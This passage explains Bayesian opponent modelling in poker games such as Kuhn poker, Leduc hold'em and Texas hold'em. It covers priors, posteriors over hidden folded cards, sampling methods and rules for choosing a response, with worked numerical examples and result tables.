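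The tree generalises because it sorts situations by features, such as the betting round, the number of players left, or the price of a call relative to the pot, rather than by complete information sets. Situations that match on the tested features share one estimate. The model is called relational because some features are relations among players and events, such as whether an opponent who is aggressive after the flop raised earlier in the game and has yet to act. The model can also use hands without a showdown, which it records as won or lost without showing cards.

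Ponsen and colleagues tested the predictions on eight players, using hands held out of the training. The learned prior was clearly better than no prior. The individual corrections generally improved with more data once the model had seen about 200 games of a player. A whole match against a person may last no longer than that, so in a short match most of the benefit would come from knowing how the population plays. The test measured only how well the model predicted actions and outcomes, not whether it won money. It also used people who had played more than 2,300 games, and a prior learned from such regulars may not suit a beginner.

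In *Building a Computer Poker Agent with Emphasis on Opponent Modeling*, Huang (2012) used records of play to build a database of playing styles, which let his program quickly estimate a new opponent's strategy. A simpler three-player version won a poker programming competition at MIT in 2011, but this is weak evidence for the prior because the result depended on the whole program.

### When the prior rules out the truth

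A prior can generalise only by giving some strategies zero or near-zero probability. A strategy that starts at zero stays there no matter what the opponent does.

The modeller from the start of this section, who considers only opponents who never or always call with the queen, can run into this problem. Suppose the opponent really calls one time in ten. The first call rules out the "never" type, so the modeller is then certain that this opponent always calls with the queen. Later folds to a bet with the king don't change this belief, because the modeller assumes that each folded card was a jack. Believing that bluffs can't succeed, the modeller stops betting the jack, which would have earned nearly 0.12 antes per hand against this opponent. A successful bluff would also have revealed the error, since the opponent could only have folded a queen.

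Ganzfried proves that the problem affects any method that considers only a fixed set of candidate strategies drawn from the prior. In one of his examples, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the candidates are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). No weighted average of the three is close to the opponent's strategy. In another, the opponent plays all three moves equally often, which is exactly the average of that example's candidates, but the posterior converges on one of them, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). In general, the posterior puts the most weight on the candidate that gives the observed play the highest probability, but averaging the candidates correctly would require the weights to stay balanced.

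A wrong model can still lead to correct play, provided the prior includes a strategy with the same best response as the true one. In the first example, the posterior settles on (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and paper is the best response both to that and to the opponent's true strategy. Similarly, if a modeller is sure that a Kuhn opponent bluffs between 20 and 40 per cent of the time and the real rate is 60, the estimate will end up near 40 and the modeller will correctly call with the queen. With an upper limit of 30 per cent, the same modeller would wrongly fold the queen every time.

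One way to avoid ruling out the opponent's actual strategy is to use a prior that covers every possible strategy. Ganzfried's convergence proof applies to a Dirichlet prior over all strategies, which is a good reason to prefer such a prior in Kuhn poker. The guarantee has little practical value in Texas hold'em, because a model with this prior has to learn the opponent's play separately at each of trillions of information sets.

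A prior could combine the two approaches. For instance, the expert's ten parameters could set the centre of a Dirichlet distribution at each information set instead of fixing the action probabilities. One revealed bluff would still shift beliefs across the whole game, and no strategy would have probability zero. But an opponent's departures from the expert's pattern would remain nearly impossible to learn in 200 hands, because the modeller would have to see each one several times at the same information set.

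## Computing the posterior when folded cards stay hidden

A Dirichlet prior over all strategies never rules out the opponent's real strategy, and it is easy to update when every card is revealed. The update is much harder when folded cards stay hidden. Most methods in use then approximate the true posterior, which introduces other problems.

### Why revealed cards can be counted

Suppose a modeller in the first seat of Kuhn poker has a Beta(2, 2) prior for ξ, the probability that the opponent bluffs with the jack after a pass. The modeller calls every bet, so every such jack reaches a showdown. In five hands with the jack, the opponent bluffs twice. The prior density is proportional to ξ(1 − ξ) and the likelihood to ξ²(1 − ξ)³. Their product,

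ξ³(1 − ξ)⁴,

is the density of a Beta(4, 5) distribution, up to a constant. The posterior has the same form as the prior, with 2 added to one parameter and 3 to the other, so two numbers hold everything the modeller has learned about ξ.

*A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) gives two conditions for this kind of counting. The prior must treat the unknown probabilities at different information sets as independent, and the data must be complete. If both hold, the probabilities remain independent after any number of hands, so the modeller can update those at each information set separately.

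A hand that ends in a fold breaks the second condition. If the modeller bets with the king and the opponent folds, the likelihood is the average of the opponent's folding rates with the queen and the jack. Multiplying the prior by this average gives two terms, one for each card the opponent might have held. Each term is a product of Dirichlet densities, but the posterior is a weighted average of the two, called a mixture.

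The tutorial also describes missing data as harder to handle when the absence depends on the missing value. Players fold bad cards more often than good ones, but under the usual online rules the fact that a card is hidden adds no information beyond the betting. This is because a card stays hidden exactly when somebody folds, the modeller sees every fold, and the likelihood already includes the betting.

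### One unseen bet

One of the simplest games that produces a mixture is the one in which the opponent holds a king or a jack and the modeller never sees which. Let q_K and q_J be the probabilities that the opponent makes a big bet with the king and with the jack, so that q_J is the bluffing rate. In an example from Ganzfried and Sun, the parameters for big and small bets are (10, 3) with the king and (4, 9) with the jack. The modeller therefore expects the opponent to bet big with 10/13 of kings (0.769) and 4/13 of jacks (0.308).

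The opponent now makes a big bet. If the hidden card was a jack, the jack's parameters should become (5, 9), and the estimated bluffing rate 5/14, or 0.357. If it was a king, the bluffing rate should stay where it was. The two cards were equally likely before the bet, so the probability of a jack is now

(4/13) ÷ (10/13 + 4/13) = 4/14,

and the new estimate is the average of the two possibilities:

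10/14 × 4/13 + 4/14 × 5/14 = 0.322.

The bet with the hidden card changes the estimate by 0.014, while a revealed bluff changes it by 0.049. The hidden card changes it less because this opponent bets big with kings so often that the card was probably a king.

The full posterior is a mixture of two descriptions of the opponent:

| Hidden card | Weight | Parameters with the king | Parameters with the jack |
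|---|---|---|---|
| king | 10/14 | 11, 3 | 4, 9 |
| jack | 4/14 | 10, 3 | 5, 9 |

One approximation keeps a single set of counts and divides the observation between the cards. Adding 10/14 to the king's big bets and 4/14 to the jack's gives a bluffing rate of 4.286/13.286, or 0.323, which is nearly right. Ganzfried and Sun give 0.308 for splitting the count, the same as before the hand, but only because they add 4/13 to the jack's big bets and a whole observation to the jack's total. This treats the card as certainly a jack and divides the bet between big and small in the proportions of the prior, which can never change the estimate.

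Even a sensible split discards the uncertainty about the hidden card, though. The mixture keeps it, so later hands can revise the probability of each card. Suppose the rules changed and the opponent showed a jack after another big bet. The probability that the earlier card was also a jack would rise from 0.286 to 0.317. A king shown after a small bet would instead raise it to 0.301, because big bets with kings would then seem slightly rarer. So a revealed king changes the estimated bluffing rate with the jack, although the prior treated the rates of big bets with jacks and kings as independent. Fractional counts don't allow this correction because they don't record which observations were uncertain.

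### The number of terms

After n unseen big bets the likelihood is proportional to (q_K + q_J)ⁿ. For n = 2 this expands to

q_K² + 2q_K q_J + q_J².

The middle term has a 2 because either of the two bets could have been the one with the jack. Multiplying each term by the prior gives the following mixture:

| Hidden cards | Weight | Parameters with the jack | Expected bluffing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
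| two kings | 0.509 | 4, 9 | 0.308 |
| one of each | 0.399 | 5, 9 | 0.357 |
| two jacks | 0.093 | 6, 9 | 0.400 |

The weighted average is 0.336. The general formula that Ganzfried and Sun print omits the 2 and the binomial coefficients that replace it in longer matches. It therefore counts the mixed case once, although that case can happen in two ways, and gives 0.331.

With m big bets and n small ones, all unseen, the correct weight for the case in which i of the big bets and j of the small bets came with kings is proportional to

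C(m, i) × C(n, j) × B(10 + i, 3 + j) × B(4 + m − i, 9 + n − j).

C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m big bets, and B(a, b) is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density of a Beta(a, b) distribution integrate to 1. The index i runs from 0 to m and j from 0 to n, so the formula has (m + 1)(n + 1) terms.

That is a mild rate of growth. A program that kept a separate term for every possible assignment of cards to 200 hands would need 2²⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁶⁰. Grouping the assignments that lead to the same counts reduces this to 10,201 if the opponent made 100 bets of each size. (The factorials inside the Beta functions soon overflow ordinary computer arithmetic, a problem that Ganzfried and Sun encountered, but working with logarithms avoids it.)

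The posterior is still manageable in Kuhn poker, because there are only three possible cards and the opponent acts at most once per hand when the modeller has the first seat. After N folds to a bet, the posterior for the three folding rates has at most (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 terms, which is 5,151 for 100 folds. Hands where the modeller passes and then folds to a bet give information about the opponent's betting rates, and the program can keep the posterior for those rates as a separate mixture of the same kind.

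This grouping stops working in larger games. In Leduc hold'em, a hidden card can affect the counts at several information sets, because the opponent may have acted three or four times before folding, and two hands rarely contribute exactly the same terms. In general, according to the tutorial, the number of components grows exponentially with the number of incomplete cases. In Texas hold'em, a fold before the flop has 1,225 possible hidden hands, so three such folds with different betting have 1,225³, or about 1.8 billion, possible combinations.

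### Drawing strategies from the prior

Southey and colleagues describe the exact calculation as an ideal and use sampling in practice. Their program draws 1,000 complete strategies from the prior at the start of a match and updates their weights by Bayes' rule after each hand. The weighted strategies approximate the posterior.

This is a form of importance sampling, a general method for studying one distribution using samples from another. It works with any prior that a program can sample from, including the expert's ten-parameter prior for Texas hold'em. Hidden cards cause no special difficulty, and each hand takes the same time to process no matter how long the match has lasted.

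But the weights soon become very unequal. Suppose each hand is, on average, 1.5 times as probable under one of the 1,000 strategies as under the next best. After 20 hands, that strategy has 1.5²⁰, or over 3,300, times the weight of the next best. Southey and colleagues saw this in Leduc hold'em against an equilibrium player, where one strategy's weight dominated those of the other 999 in fewer than 20 hands. By then, their three ways of responding to the posterior (averaging over it, taking its most probable strategy, or drawing a strategy from it at random) had become almost the same.

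With a Dirichlet prior, the true posterior after 20 hands is still broad, because the modeller has no observations from most information sets. The posterior over the sampled strategies concentrates on one of them only because the sample contains so few alternatives.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, to calculate how many draws are enough. The divergence of the posterior from the prior, L, is the logarithm of the ratio of posterior density to prior density, averaged over the posterior. The sample must contain roughly e^L draws. Fewer are likely to give a bad estimate, and many more are unnecessary.

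For independent Dirichlet priors and revealed cards, the divergences at different information sets add, so the numbers of draws required multiply. If an opponent has made the same choice five times out of five at an information set with two actions and a Beta(2, 2) prior, the posterior is Beta(7, 2), and its divergence from the prior is 0.89. One such information set requires two or three draws, ten require about 7,700, and twenty require about 59 million. A sample of 1,000 draws would be too small for an opponent with ten clear habits, even if the modeller had learned nothing else.

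A program may fail to detect a bad estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common check, which estimates the variance of the result from the sample itself, can indicate success when the estimate is badly wrong. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the result only if this average is small, say below 0.01. Southey and colleagues' sample would have failed this test almost immediately. But a bad estimate can also pass, because if none of the draws lands near the opponent's real strategy, they may all fit about equally badly and have similar weights.

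### More hands do not repair a fixed sample

Ganzfried proves that a long match may not make up for a poor sample, using the two rock-paper-scissors examples from the discussion of priors.

In the first, the opponent plays rock 80 per cent of the time, so ten typical rounds contain eight rocks, one paper and one scissors. This record is 36 times as likely under the candidate (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as under (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and 610 times as likely as under (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). After 20 typical rounds, the ratio between the best candidate and the next best is almost 1,300 to 1. The estimate for rock therefore settles at 0.5 and can never reach 0.8, since no candidate has a probability of rock above 0.5.

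In the second example, the candidates average out to the opponent's true strategy, which is to play every move equally often. A modeller who always weighted them equally would give each move its correct probability, but Bayes' rule doesn't keep the weights equal. For three rounds with one of each move, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) gives the record a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032. This is the highest figure in the sample, so that candidate eventually takes all the weight. The true strategy would give 0.037, but it isn't in the sample.

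Both outcomes follow from a known property of Bayesian inference. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that, for a finite set of candidates, the posterior settles on the one from which the true distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, provided there is a single closest candidate. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to much more general priors, whose posteriors concentrate near the closest points that the prior allows. With the expert's ten-parameter prior, the program therefore can't recover the strategy of an opponent who doesn't fit the expert's pattern, however many strategies it draws. A Dirichlet prior allows every strategy, so the error in that case comes entirely from the sample.

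Ganzfried and Sun tried a sample of ten strategies in their king-or-jack game, and its results got worse as more hands were played, which is odd for a learning method. The collapse of the weights would explain this. Early in the match, the program averages over all ten strategies, which is a fair approximation to the prior mean. Later it relies on one of them, which may be further from the opponent's strategy than the average was.

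Ganzfried doubts that drawing fresh strategies during the match would help, because the program would have to run each new strategy through all the earlier hands, which takes as much computation as including it in the sample from the start. This objection holds for strategies drawn from the prior, but it seems weaker for strategies drawn close to those that have done well so far, since these are much more likely to be useful than the average draw. Particle filters, which Chatterjee and Diaconis mention in their survey of related work, do something similar by copying the samples with large weights and dropping the others. Copying alone adds no new strategies, so it would have to be combined with small random changes.

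Gibbs sampling, which the tutorial describes for incomplete data in general, also avoids the problem, by drawing the hidden cards instead of the strategies. The program first guesses a card for every folded hand, which completes the record so that counting works again. It then removes the guess for one hand and draws a new card using the counts from all the other hands.

Suppose that the king-or-jack opponent has made ten unseen big bets and the current guess is seven kings and three jacks. The program removes one of the jacks. The remaining counts give parameters of (17, 3) for the king and (6, 9) for the jack, so the expected rates of big bets are 17/20 = 0.85 and 6/15 = 0.4. The new guess is a jack with probability

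0.4 ÷ (0.85 + 0.4) = 0.32.

The program repeats this pass through the hands many times and records the estimated bluffing rate as it goes. The average of these estimates approaches the exact posterior mean, and early draws from the prior do not limit the answer. The method is slower because new hands affect the guesses about old ones, and according to the tutorial, such methods are often impractical with large amounts of data. But a match of 200 hands is not a large amount of data, so it is a little surprising that neither Southey and colleagues nor Ganzfried include such a sampler in their experiments. Southey and colleagues say only that more effective sampling techniques might be possible. Ganzfried's proofs concern strategies drawn at the start of the match, so they do not apply to this sampler.

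### Searching for the most probable strategy

Ganzfried's own solution looks for the single most probable strategy, the highest point of the posterior, instead of computing the full posterior. The search covers all strategies, so it doesn't depend on a sample. In most problems with missing data, such a search can stop at a local maximum, a point higher than its surroundings that may be well below the true peak. The tutorial describes two standard methods that guarantee only a local maximum: gradient ascent, and an algorithm that alternates between filling in expected counts and re-estimating the probabilities.

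Ganzfried avoids this by changing how the program represents a strategy. In the Leduc hand where the opponent raised in the first round and folded in the second, the likelihood contains, for each possible card, the probability of the raise times the probability of the fold. Both are unknown, and products of unknowns can create several separate peaks. A realisation plan replaces each product with a single number, y(raise, fold), which is the probability that the opponent, holding that card, would choose to raise and then fold, given the board card and the modeller's actions. If an opponent with a jack raises one time in ten and then folds nine times in ten, y(raise) is 0.1 and y(raise, fold) is 0.09.

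In a realisation plan, the values for all the continuations at a later decision must add up to the value for the sequence that led there. In the Leduc example, y(raise, fold), y(raise, call) and y(raise, raise) must add up to y(raise). These constraints are linear equations, and any non-negative solution corresponds to a real strategy.

The likelihood of a fold hand is now a plain weighted sum of the unknowns, with one term for each course of play that the modeller cannot distinguish. The program chooses y to maximise

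Σ_r (a_r − 1) ln y_r + Σ_hands ln( Σ_h c_h y_h ).

The first sum is the logarithm of the prior, where r runs over the opponent's sequences of actions and a_r is the prior parameter for sequence r. In the second sum, h runs over the ways one observed hand could have gone, c_h is the probability of the deal in h, and y_h is the value of the opponent's sequence in h. A hand that ends in a showdown has only one term inside the logarithm.

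The logarithm of a weighted sum is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. The prior terms are concave too if every a_r is at least 1, and a sum of concave functions is concave. A concave function has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so a program that keeps moving uphill will reach the maximum. Ganzfried uses projected gradient ascent, which takes a step in the steepest direction, replaces the result with the nearest valid realisation plan, and repeats until the plan hardly changes. He presents this as minimising the negative of the function, which is a convex problem. His convergence proof applies to the estimate that this search produces.

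The requirement that a_r be at least 1 applies to the parameters of the realisation plan, which match the ordinary Dirichlet parameters only where the opponent has no further decision in the hand. Rewriting the prior in terms of y divides by y(raise) at every decision that can follow the raise, and each division lowers the exponent of y(raise). If a raise can lead to one further decision with parameters (2, 2, 2), the raise needs a Dirichlet parameter of at least 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. This minimum rises with every further decision that could follow. The Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) prior that Southey and colleagues place at every information set in Leduc hold'em doesn't satisfy the requirement.

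A modeller can choose larger parameters for the early decisions, but this amounts to assuming, before the match begins, that the opponent's first-round play has already been observed many times. The program would then learn slowly about the first round, where most of the evidence comes from. With smaller parameters, it could still find a local maximum, but with no guarantee that this is the global maximum. With more than two players, concavity fails because several opponents' unknown probabilities are multiplied together, and no single player's realisation plan can represent the product.

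A distribution's peak can also differ from its mean. In the king-or-jack game, the most probable bluffing rate under the prior is 3/11, or 0.273, while the mean is 0.308. After one big bet with the card unseen, the most probable rate rises to 0.289 and the mean to 0.322. Ganzfried acknowledges that the mean would be the better basis for a response, but uses the most probable strategy because the mean is intractable in general. The two converge as evidence accumulates, so the difference matters most in the short matches a modeller can expect against people.

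### The Kuhn poker test

Ganzfried compared the methods in 3,000-hand matches against the 100 random Kuhn opponents mentioned earlier. The opponents sat in the second seat, where a player acts at most once in a hand, so their prior, with every parameter equal to 2, satisfies the condition for concavity.

Three programs shared a sample of ten strategies, which was redrawn for each opponent and kept for the whole match. The first played a Bayesian best response (BBR), the strategy with the highest expected payoff averaged over the posterior. The second played a MAP response, a best response to the most probable strategy in the sample. The third played Thompson's response, a best response to a strategy drawn at random according to the weights. The fourth program used the full search. To reduce luck, Ganzfried gave all four the same cards and random numbers, and measured the expected value of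 each program's strategy instead of its actual winnings. The table gives the results at the final hand, in antes per hand. The last column shows how much of the difference between the best equilibrium strategy and a perfect response each program captured.

| Strategy | Expected winnings | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 | 100% |
| Full search for the most probable strategy | 0.573 | 99% |
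| BBR, ten samples | 0.557 | 95% |
| Thompson's response, ten samples | 0.547 | 93% |
| MAP response, ten samples | 0.537 | 90% |
| Best equilibrium strategy | 0.173 | 0% |

The sampling programs improved little after the first few hundred hands, as expected once their weights had settled on one of the ten strategies. The full search overtook them within the first hundred hands and ended within 0.003 of a perfect response.

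The failure to converge cost little money, however. Six probabilities describe an opponent in the second seat of Kuhn poker, and ten random draws can hardly cover all the combinations, yet the sampled BBR still won 95 per cent of what was available. The full search won 0.016 antes more per hand, which would add up to about 3 antes over a 200-hand match, much less than the variation due to luck.

Ten samples is also a weak version of the rival method. Southey and colleagues used 1,000 in the much larger game of Leduc hold'em. That many would have taken little computation in Kuhn poker and might have closed most of the gap. The opponents were also drawn from the prior that all four programs used, so the test doesn't show how well the full search works when the prior describes the opponent badly.

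The most useful comparison would have been with the exact posterior mean. This is infeasible to compute in Texas hold'em but feasible in Kuhn poker, where even 1,000 folds to a bet would produce a mixture of only about half a million terms. Against opponents drawn from its prior, a program that responded to the exact mean would do at least as well on average as any other, if each hand is considered separately. Its results in the first hundred hands would show how much the full search loses by using the posterior's peak instead of its mean.

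## Choosing a response to an uncertain opponent model

The posterior usually leaves several opponent types possible, and the best response to one may lose money to another. Suppose a modeller in the first seat of Kuhn poker thinks the opponent bluffs with either 20 per cent of jacks (probability 0.6) or 80 per cent (probability 0.4). Calling a bet with the queen is better than folding only if the bluffing rate ξ is above 1/3, so the modeller should fold to the first type and call the second.

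Southey and colleagues consider three rules for choosing a response. Under each, the modeller works out a complete strategy before the hand and follows it throughout. Below, p(τ) is the posterior over opponent strategies τ, and u(σ, τ) is the modeller's expected winnings from playing strategy σ against τ.

- Bayesian best response (BBR): choose the σ that maximises ∫ u(σ, τ) p(τ) dτ.
- MAP response: find the τ that maximises p(τ), and play a best response to it.
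- Thompson's response: draw one τ at random from p(τ), and play a best response to it. W. R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933.

In the example they lead to different play with the queen:

| Rule | Response to a bet | Average gain over folding, antes per hand |
|---|---|---|
| BBR | call, because the average bluffing rate is 0.44 | 0.053 |
| MAP | fold, because the first type is more likely | 0 |
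| Thompson's | call in 40 per cent of hands | 0.021 |

The MAP response is wrong because a call gains much more against the second type than it loses against the first. BBR accounts for the size of these gains and losses, whereas MAP depends only on which type is more probable.

BBR also takes the most computation. A program using MAP or Thompson's needs the best response to just one strategy, but with BBR it must average over every strategy in the posterior. With a sample of 1,000, it evaluates 1,000 strategies for each way the hand could go. Southey and colleagues used BBR in Leduc hold'em but did not implement it for Texas hold'em.

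### Working backwards through a hand

A program can compute a BBR with Expectimax, a standard method for making decisions when some events are random. Expectimax builds a tree of everything that could happen in the hand, in the order the modeller would observe it. The modeller's own card comes first, followed by the actions and any board cards. The opponent's card comes last, at the leaves, even in hands where the modeller would never see it.

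The program values each leaf at the modeller's winnings multiplied by the probability of the deal and by the posterior probability that the opponent would take the actions on that branch. It then works back towards the root. Where a card or the opponent's action determines the next branch, it adds the branches' values. Where the modeller acts, it keeps the largest value and records the action that gives it.

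Take the queen again, and suppose the opponent always bets the king after a pass. The opponent is equally likely to have the king or the jack. These are the leaves after the modeller passes:

| Opponent's card and action | Probability | Value if the modeller folds | Value if the modeller calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| jack, bet | ½ × 0.44 = 0.22 | −0.22 | +0.44 |
| king, bet | ½ × 1 = 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
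| Total after a bet | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.56 |

Calling has the larger total, so the program keeps −0.56. If the opponent has the jack and passes, which has probability 0.28, the modeller wins 1. Passing with the queen is therefore worth 0.28 − 0.56 = −0.28. Opening with a bet would be worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5, since the opponent folds with the jack and calls with the king. The BBR is to pass and then call a bet.

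A strategy fixed before the hand can still account for what a bet reveals about the opponent. The type who bluffs more is more likely to bet, and seeing a bet makes the two types equally probable. The leaf values already include this update because each type contributes to them in proportion to how often it would bet.

In symbols, the program computes

Σ_C Σ_R₁ max_A₁ Σ_B₁ … Σ_Rₖ max_Aₖ Σ_Bₖ Σ_D P(C, D, R) V(H) ∫ ∏ τ(Bᵢ | D, Zᵢ) p(τ) dτ,

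where V(H) is the modeller's winnings in hand H and the other letters have the same meanings as before. Southey and colleagues leave out the deck probability, P(C, D, R). This is safe only if every hand in the sum deals the same number of cards. In Leduc hold'em, a given pair of private cards has probability 1/30, and the same pair with a given board card has probability 1/120. Without these factors, hands that reach the second round would count four times too much.

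Keeping the best action at each decision point in the tree gives the best complete strategy. If the modeller randomises at some point, the value there is a weighted average of the branches' values, which can't exceed the largest. So no strategy can beat the value the program finds at the root. The recorded actions achieve this value, and the modeller can play them because each decision point corresponds to one of the modeller's information sets.

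This last step depends on leaving the opponent's card until the end. A program that put the card at the top of the tree would choose separately for each card, calling the jack and folding to the king. It would value the position after a bet at 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06, a value that a player who can't see the card could not achieve.

### Responding to the average opponent

The modeller can also average the opponent's possible strategies first and then find a best response to that average. Ganzfried and Sun prove that this gives the same result. Call a complete plan with no randomising a pure strategy, s, and let τ(s) be the probability that an opponent using τ follows plan s. Then u(σ, τ) = Σ_s τ(s) u(σ, s), and so

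∫ u(σ, τ) p(τ) dτ = Σ_s u(σ, s) ∫ τ(s) p(τ) dτ = Σ_s τ̄(s) u(σ, s) = u(σ, τ̄),

where τ̄ is the mean strategy, which follows each plan s with its average probability. The proof only changes the order of a sum and an integral. It works because the payoff is linear in the probabilities τ(s).

For the current hand, only the mean bluffing frequency matters. The modeller in the example should play the queen as they would against someone known to bluff 44 per cent of the time, even though neither opponent type bluffs at that rate.

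The mean has to be over complete plans, though, because averaging the action probabilities separately at each information set can give the wrong answer. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be someone who always raises or someone who never does. The probability of two raises in a row is 1/2. Averaging each decision separately gives a raise probability of 1/2 each time, and therefore 1/4 for two raises. If a line of play wins 2 units when the opponent raises twice and loses 1 otherwise, its true value is +0.5, but the separate averages give −0.25, so the modeller would reject a profitable play.

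A strategy is usually described by the probability of each action. Kroer (2022) explains in *Lecture Note 6* that the payoff isn't linear in these probabilities, because the probability of reaching the end of a hand involves a product of them. A realisation plan represents each such product as a single number, which makes the payoff linear. Ganzfried accordingly states that in two-player games with perfect recall, where players never forget what they have seen and done, the modeller can average realisation plans instead of pure strategies. In the example, the average plan gives "raise, then raise" the correct value, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

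The modeller can turn the average plan back into action probabilities. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, use the necessary formula to average a program's own past strategies. For two strategies with weights λ₁ and λ₂, the probability of action a at information set I is

τ̄(a | I) = [λ₁ y₁(I) τ₁(a | I) + λ₂ y₂(I) τ₂(a | I)] / [λ₁ y₁(I) + λ₂ y₂(I)],

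where y₁(I) is the probability that a player using the first strategy would take the actions that lead to I, and y₂(I) is the same for the second. In the raising example, the first raise has probability 1/2. After it, the never-raiser has y₂ = 0 and drops out, so the second raise has probability 1. This is Bayes' rule applied within the hand.

According to *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014), a single behaviour strategy can reproduce any distribution over finitely many behaviour strategies if the game has perfect recall. In an example from *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), a player chooses a or b and then c or d, playing a then c half the time and b then d the other half. A player who has forgotten the first choice can't do this by randomising separately at each choice, because a would then sometimes be followed by d. Poker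 players remember their own bets in a hand, so poker meets the condition.

Averaging the opponent's probabilities separately for each decision is accurate when they are independent under the posterior, because the mean of their product then equals the product of their means. Independent Dirichlet priors keep them independent as long as every card is revealed, but hidden cards turn the posterior into a mixture, which makes them dependent. Under the expert's ten-parameter prior, they are dependent from the start because a single parameter b controls all bluffing. Suppose the opponent bluffs with probability 0.08b on the turn and 0.2b on the river, and b has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The mean of b² is 1.25, so the probability of bluffing on both rounds is 0.016 × 1.25 = 0.02. Multiplying the separate averages gives 0.016, which is a fifth too low.

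### When to call a possible bluff

In Ganzfried and Sun's king-or-jack game, the modeller always holds the queen and the pot starts at $2. If the opponent makes the big bet of $10, folding loses the modeller's $1 share of the pot. Calling wins $11 against the jack and loses $11 against the king. If P is the probability of the jack, calling is better when

11P − 11(1 − P) > −1,

which simplifies to P > 5/11. The opponent holds each card equally often, so after a big bet P = q_J/(q_J + q_K), where q_J and q_K are the mean rates of betting big with each card. Calling therefore pays if

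q_J > (5/6) q_K.

The modeller needs to know how often the opponent bets big both with kings and with jacks. Even a high bluffing rate does not justify a call if it is well below the rate of big bets with kings. In equilibrium, the opponent bets big with every king and with 5/6 of jacks, which makes calling and folding equally good.

For the opponent whose counts of big and small bets start at (10, 3) with the king and (4, 9) with the jack, the estimates from the previous section lead to the following decisions:

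| Evidence so far | Mean rate with the jack | Mean rate with the king | Jack rate needed for a call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prior only | 0.308 | 0.769 | 0.641 | fold |
| one big bet, card unseen | 0.322 | 0.781 | 0.651 | fold |
| two big bets, cards unseen | 0.336 | 0.791 | 0.660 | fold |
| one revealed bluff | 0.357 | 0.769 | 0.641 | fold |

None of these estimates is close to the threshold. Under the prior, calling a big bet would lose $4.71 on average, while folding would lose $1. The exact update and the approximations differ only in the second or third decimal place, which is too little to change the decision. The modeller would need to see 13 bluffs in a row, with no jack making a small bet, before a call became worthwhile. Unseen big bets also increase the estimate for the king, so the jack would have to bluff more often to justify a call.

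The small bet is $1, so calling is profitable if P > 1/4. This opponent makes small bets mostly with jacks, which puts P at 0.75, so the modeller should call. Under the same beliefs about the opponent, the modeller folds to the other bet.

### A test of the three rules

Ganzfried and Sun compared the rules in this game against opponents drawn from a prior with every parameter equal to 2. The modeller never saw the opponent's card. In the table, the program "exact BBR" computed the posterior mean by formula, and the next three programs used 1,000 sampled strategies. Results are in dollars per hand.

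| Strategy | At the start | After 25 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Exact BBR | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BBR, sampled | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| MAP, sampled | −0.165 | −0.266 |
| Thompson's, sampled | −0.210 | −0.300 |
| Equilibrium strategy | −0.375 | −0.375 |

BBR scores much higher, as it must against opponents drawn from its own prior, but even the exact version learns nothing. Ganzfried and Sun conclude that a modeller needs to see some private cards to improve on the prior. The test's design rules out learning because the prior treats the king and the jack identically, and a bet made with an unseen card doesn't distinguish them either. The mean rates for the two cards therefore always stay equal, so P is always 1/2 and the BBR is always to call, which breaks even on average.

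This symmetry also casts doubt on the result for MAP. The true posterior has a single peak, which by symmetry must lie where the two rates are equal. An exact MAP response would therefore also call every bet and do as well as BBR. The losses in the table arise because MAP's strategy was chosen from a random sample of strategies, and the two rates usually differ in a sampled strategy.

Thompson's response has a disadvantage in this game because, even with the exact posterior, a random draw will sometimes have a much lower rate for the jack than for the king, and the modeller will then fold. Since calling breaks even on average and folding loses $1, a result of −$0.21 means that the modeller folded about 21 per cent of the time. Playing more hands doesn't fix this, because the modeller never sees the evidence that would narrow the posterior.

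With ten samples instead of 1,000, BBR loses its advantage. After 100 hands it was down to −0.313, slightly worse than MAP at −0.308.

The strategy MAP selects also depends on how the modeller describes strategies, a weakness this test couldn't show. Suppose an opponent first decides whether to raise and, if so, later decides whether to raise again, with independent Beta(2, 2) priors for both. The density over the two action probabilities peaks at 1/2 for each. Converting it to a density over realisation plans divides it by the probability of the first raise, which moves the peak for that raise to zero. The mean is 1/2 either way. Ganzfried defines his estimate as the peak over realisation plans.

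### Paying to learn about the opponent

BBR maximises the expected winnings of the current hand, but it does not account for how the choice of strategy affects what the modeller learns for later hands. Suppose a Kuhn modeller in the first seat knows that the opponent bluffs with 60 per cent of jacks. The opponent's calling rate with the queen, η, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, so its mean is 0.4. Betting is better than passing with the jack only if η is below 1/3, and with the king only if η is above 0.6. The BBR is therefore never to open with a bet. But the modeller can learn about η only from the opponent's responses to bets, so its estimate stays at 0.4 for the rest of the match.

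If the true η is 0.1, this costs the modeller 0.117 antes per hand in missed bluffs. If it is 0.7, it costs 0.017 in missed bets with the king. Knowing η would be worth 0.067 antes per hand on average, or nearly 7 antes over 100 hands in that seat. A test bluff with the jack costs 0.1 antes on average. If the opponent folds, the opponent's card must have been the queen, and the estimate of η drops to 0.25, which makes further bluffs profitable. If the opponent calls with the queen, the estimate rises to 0.625, and the modeller should start betting kings. The test recovers its cost if at least eight more hands remain in that seat.

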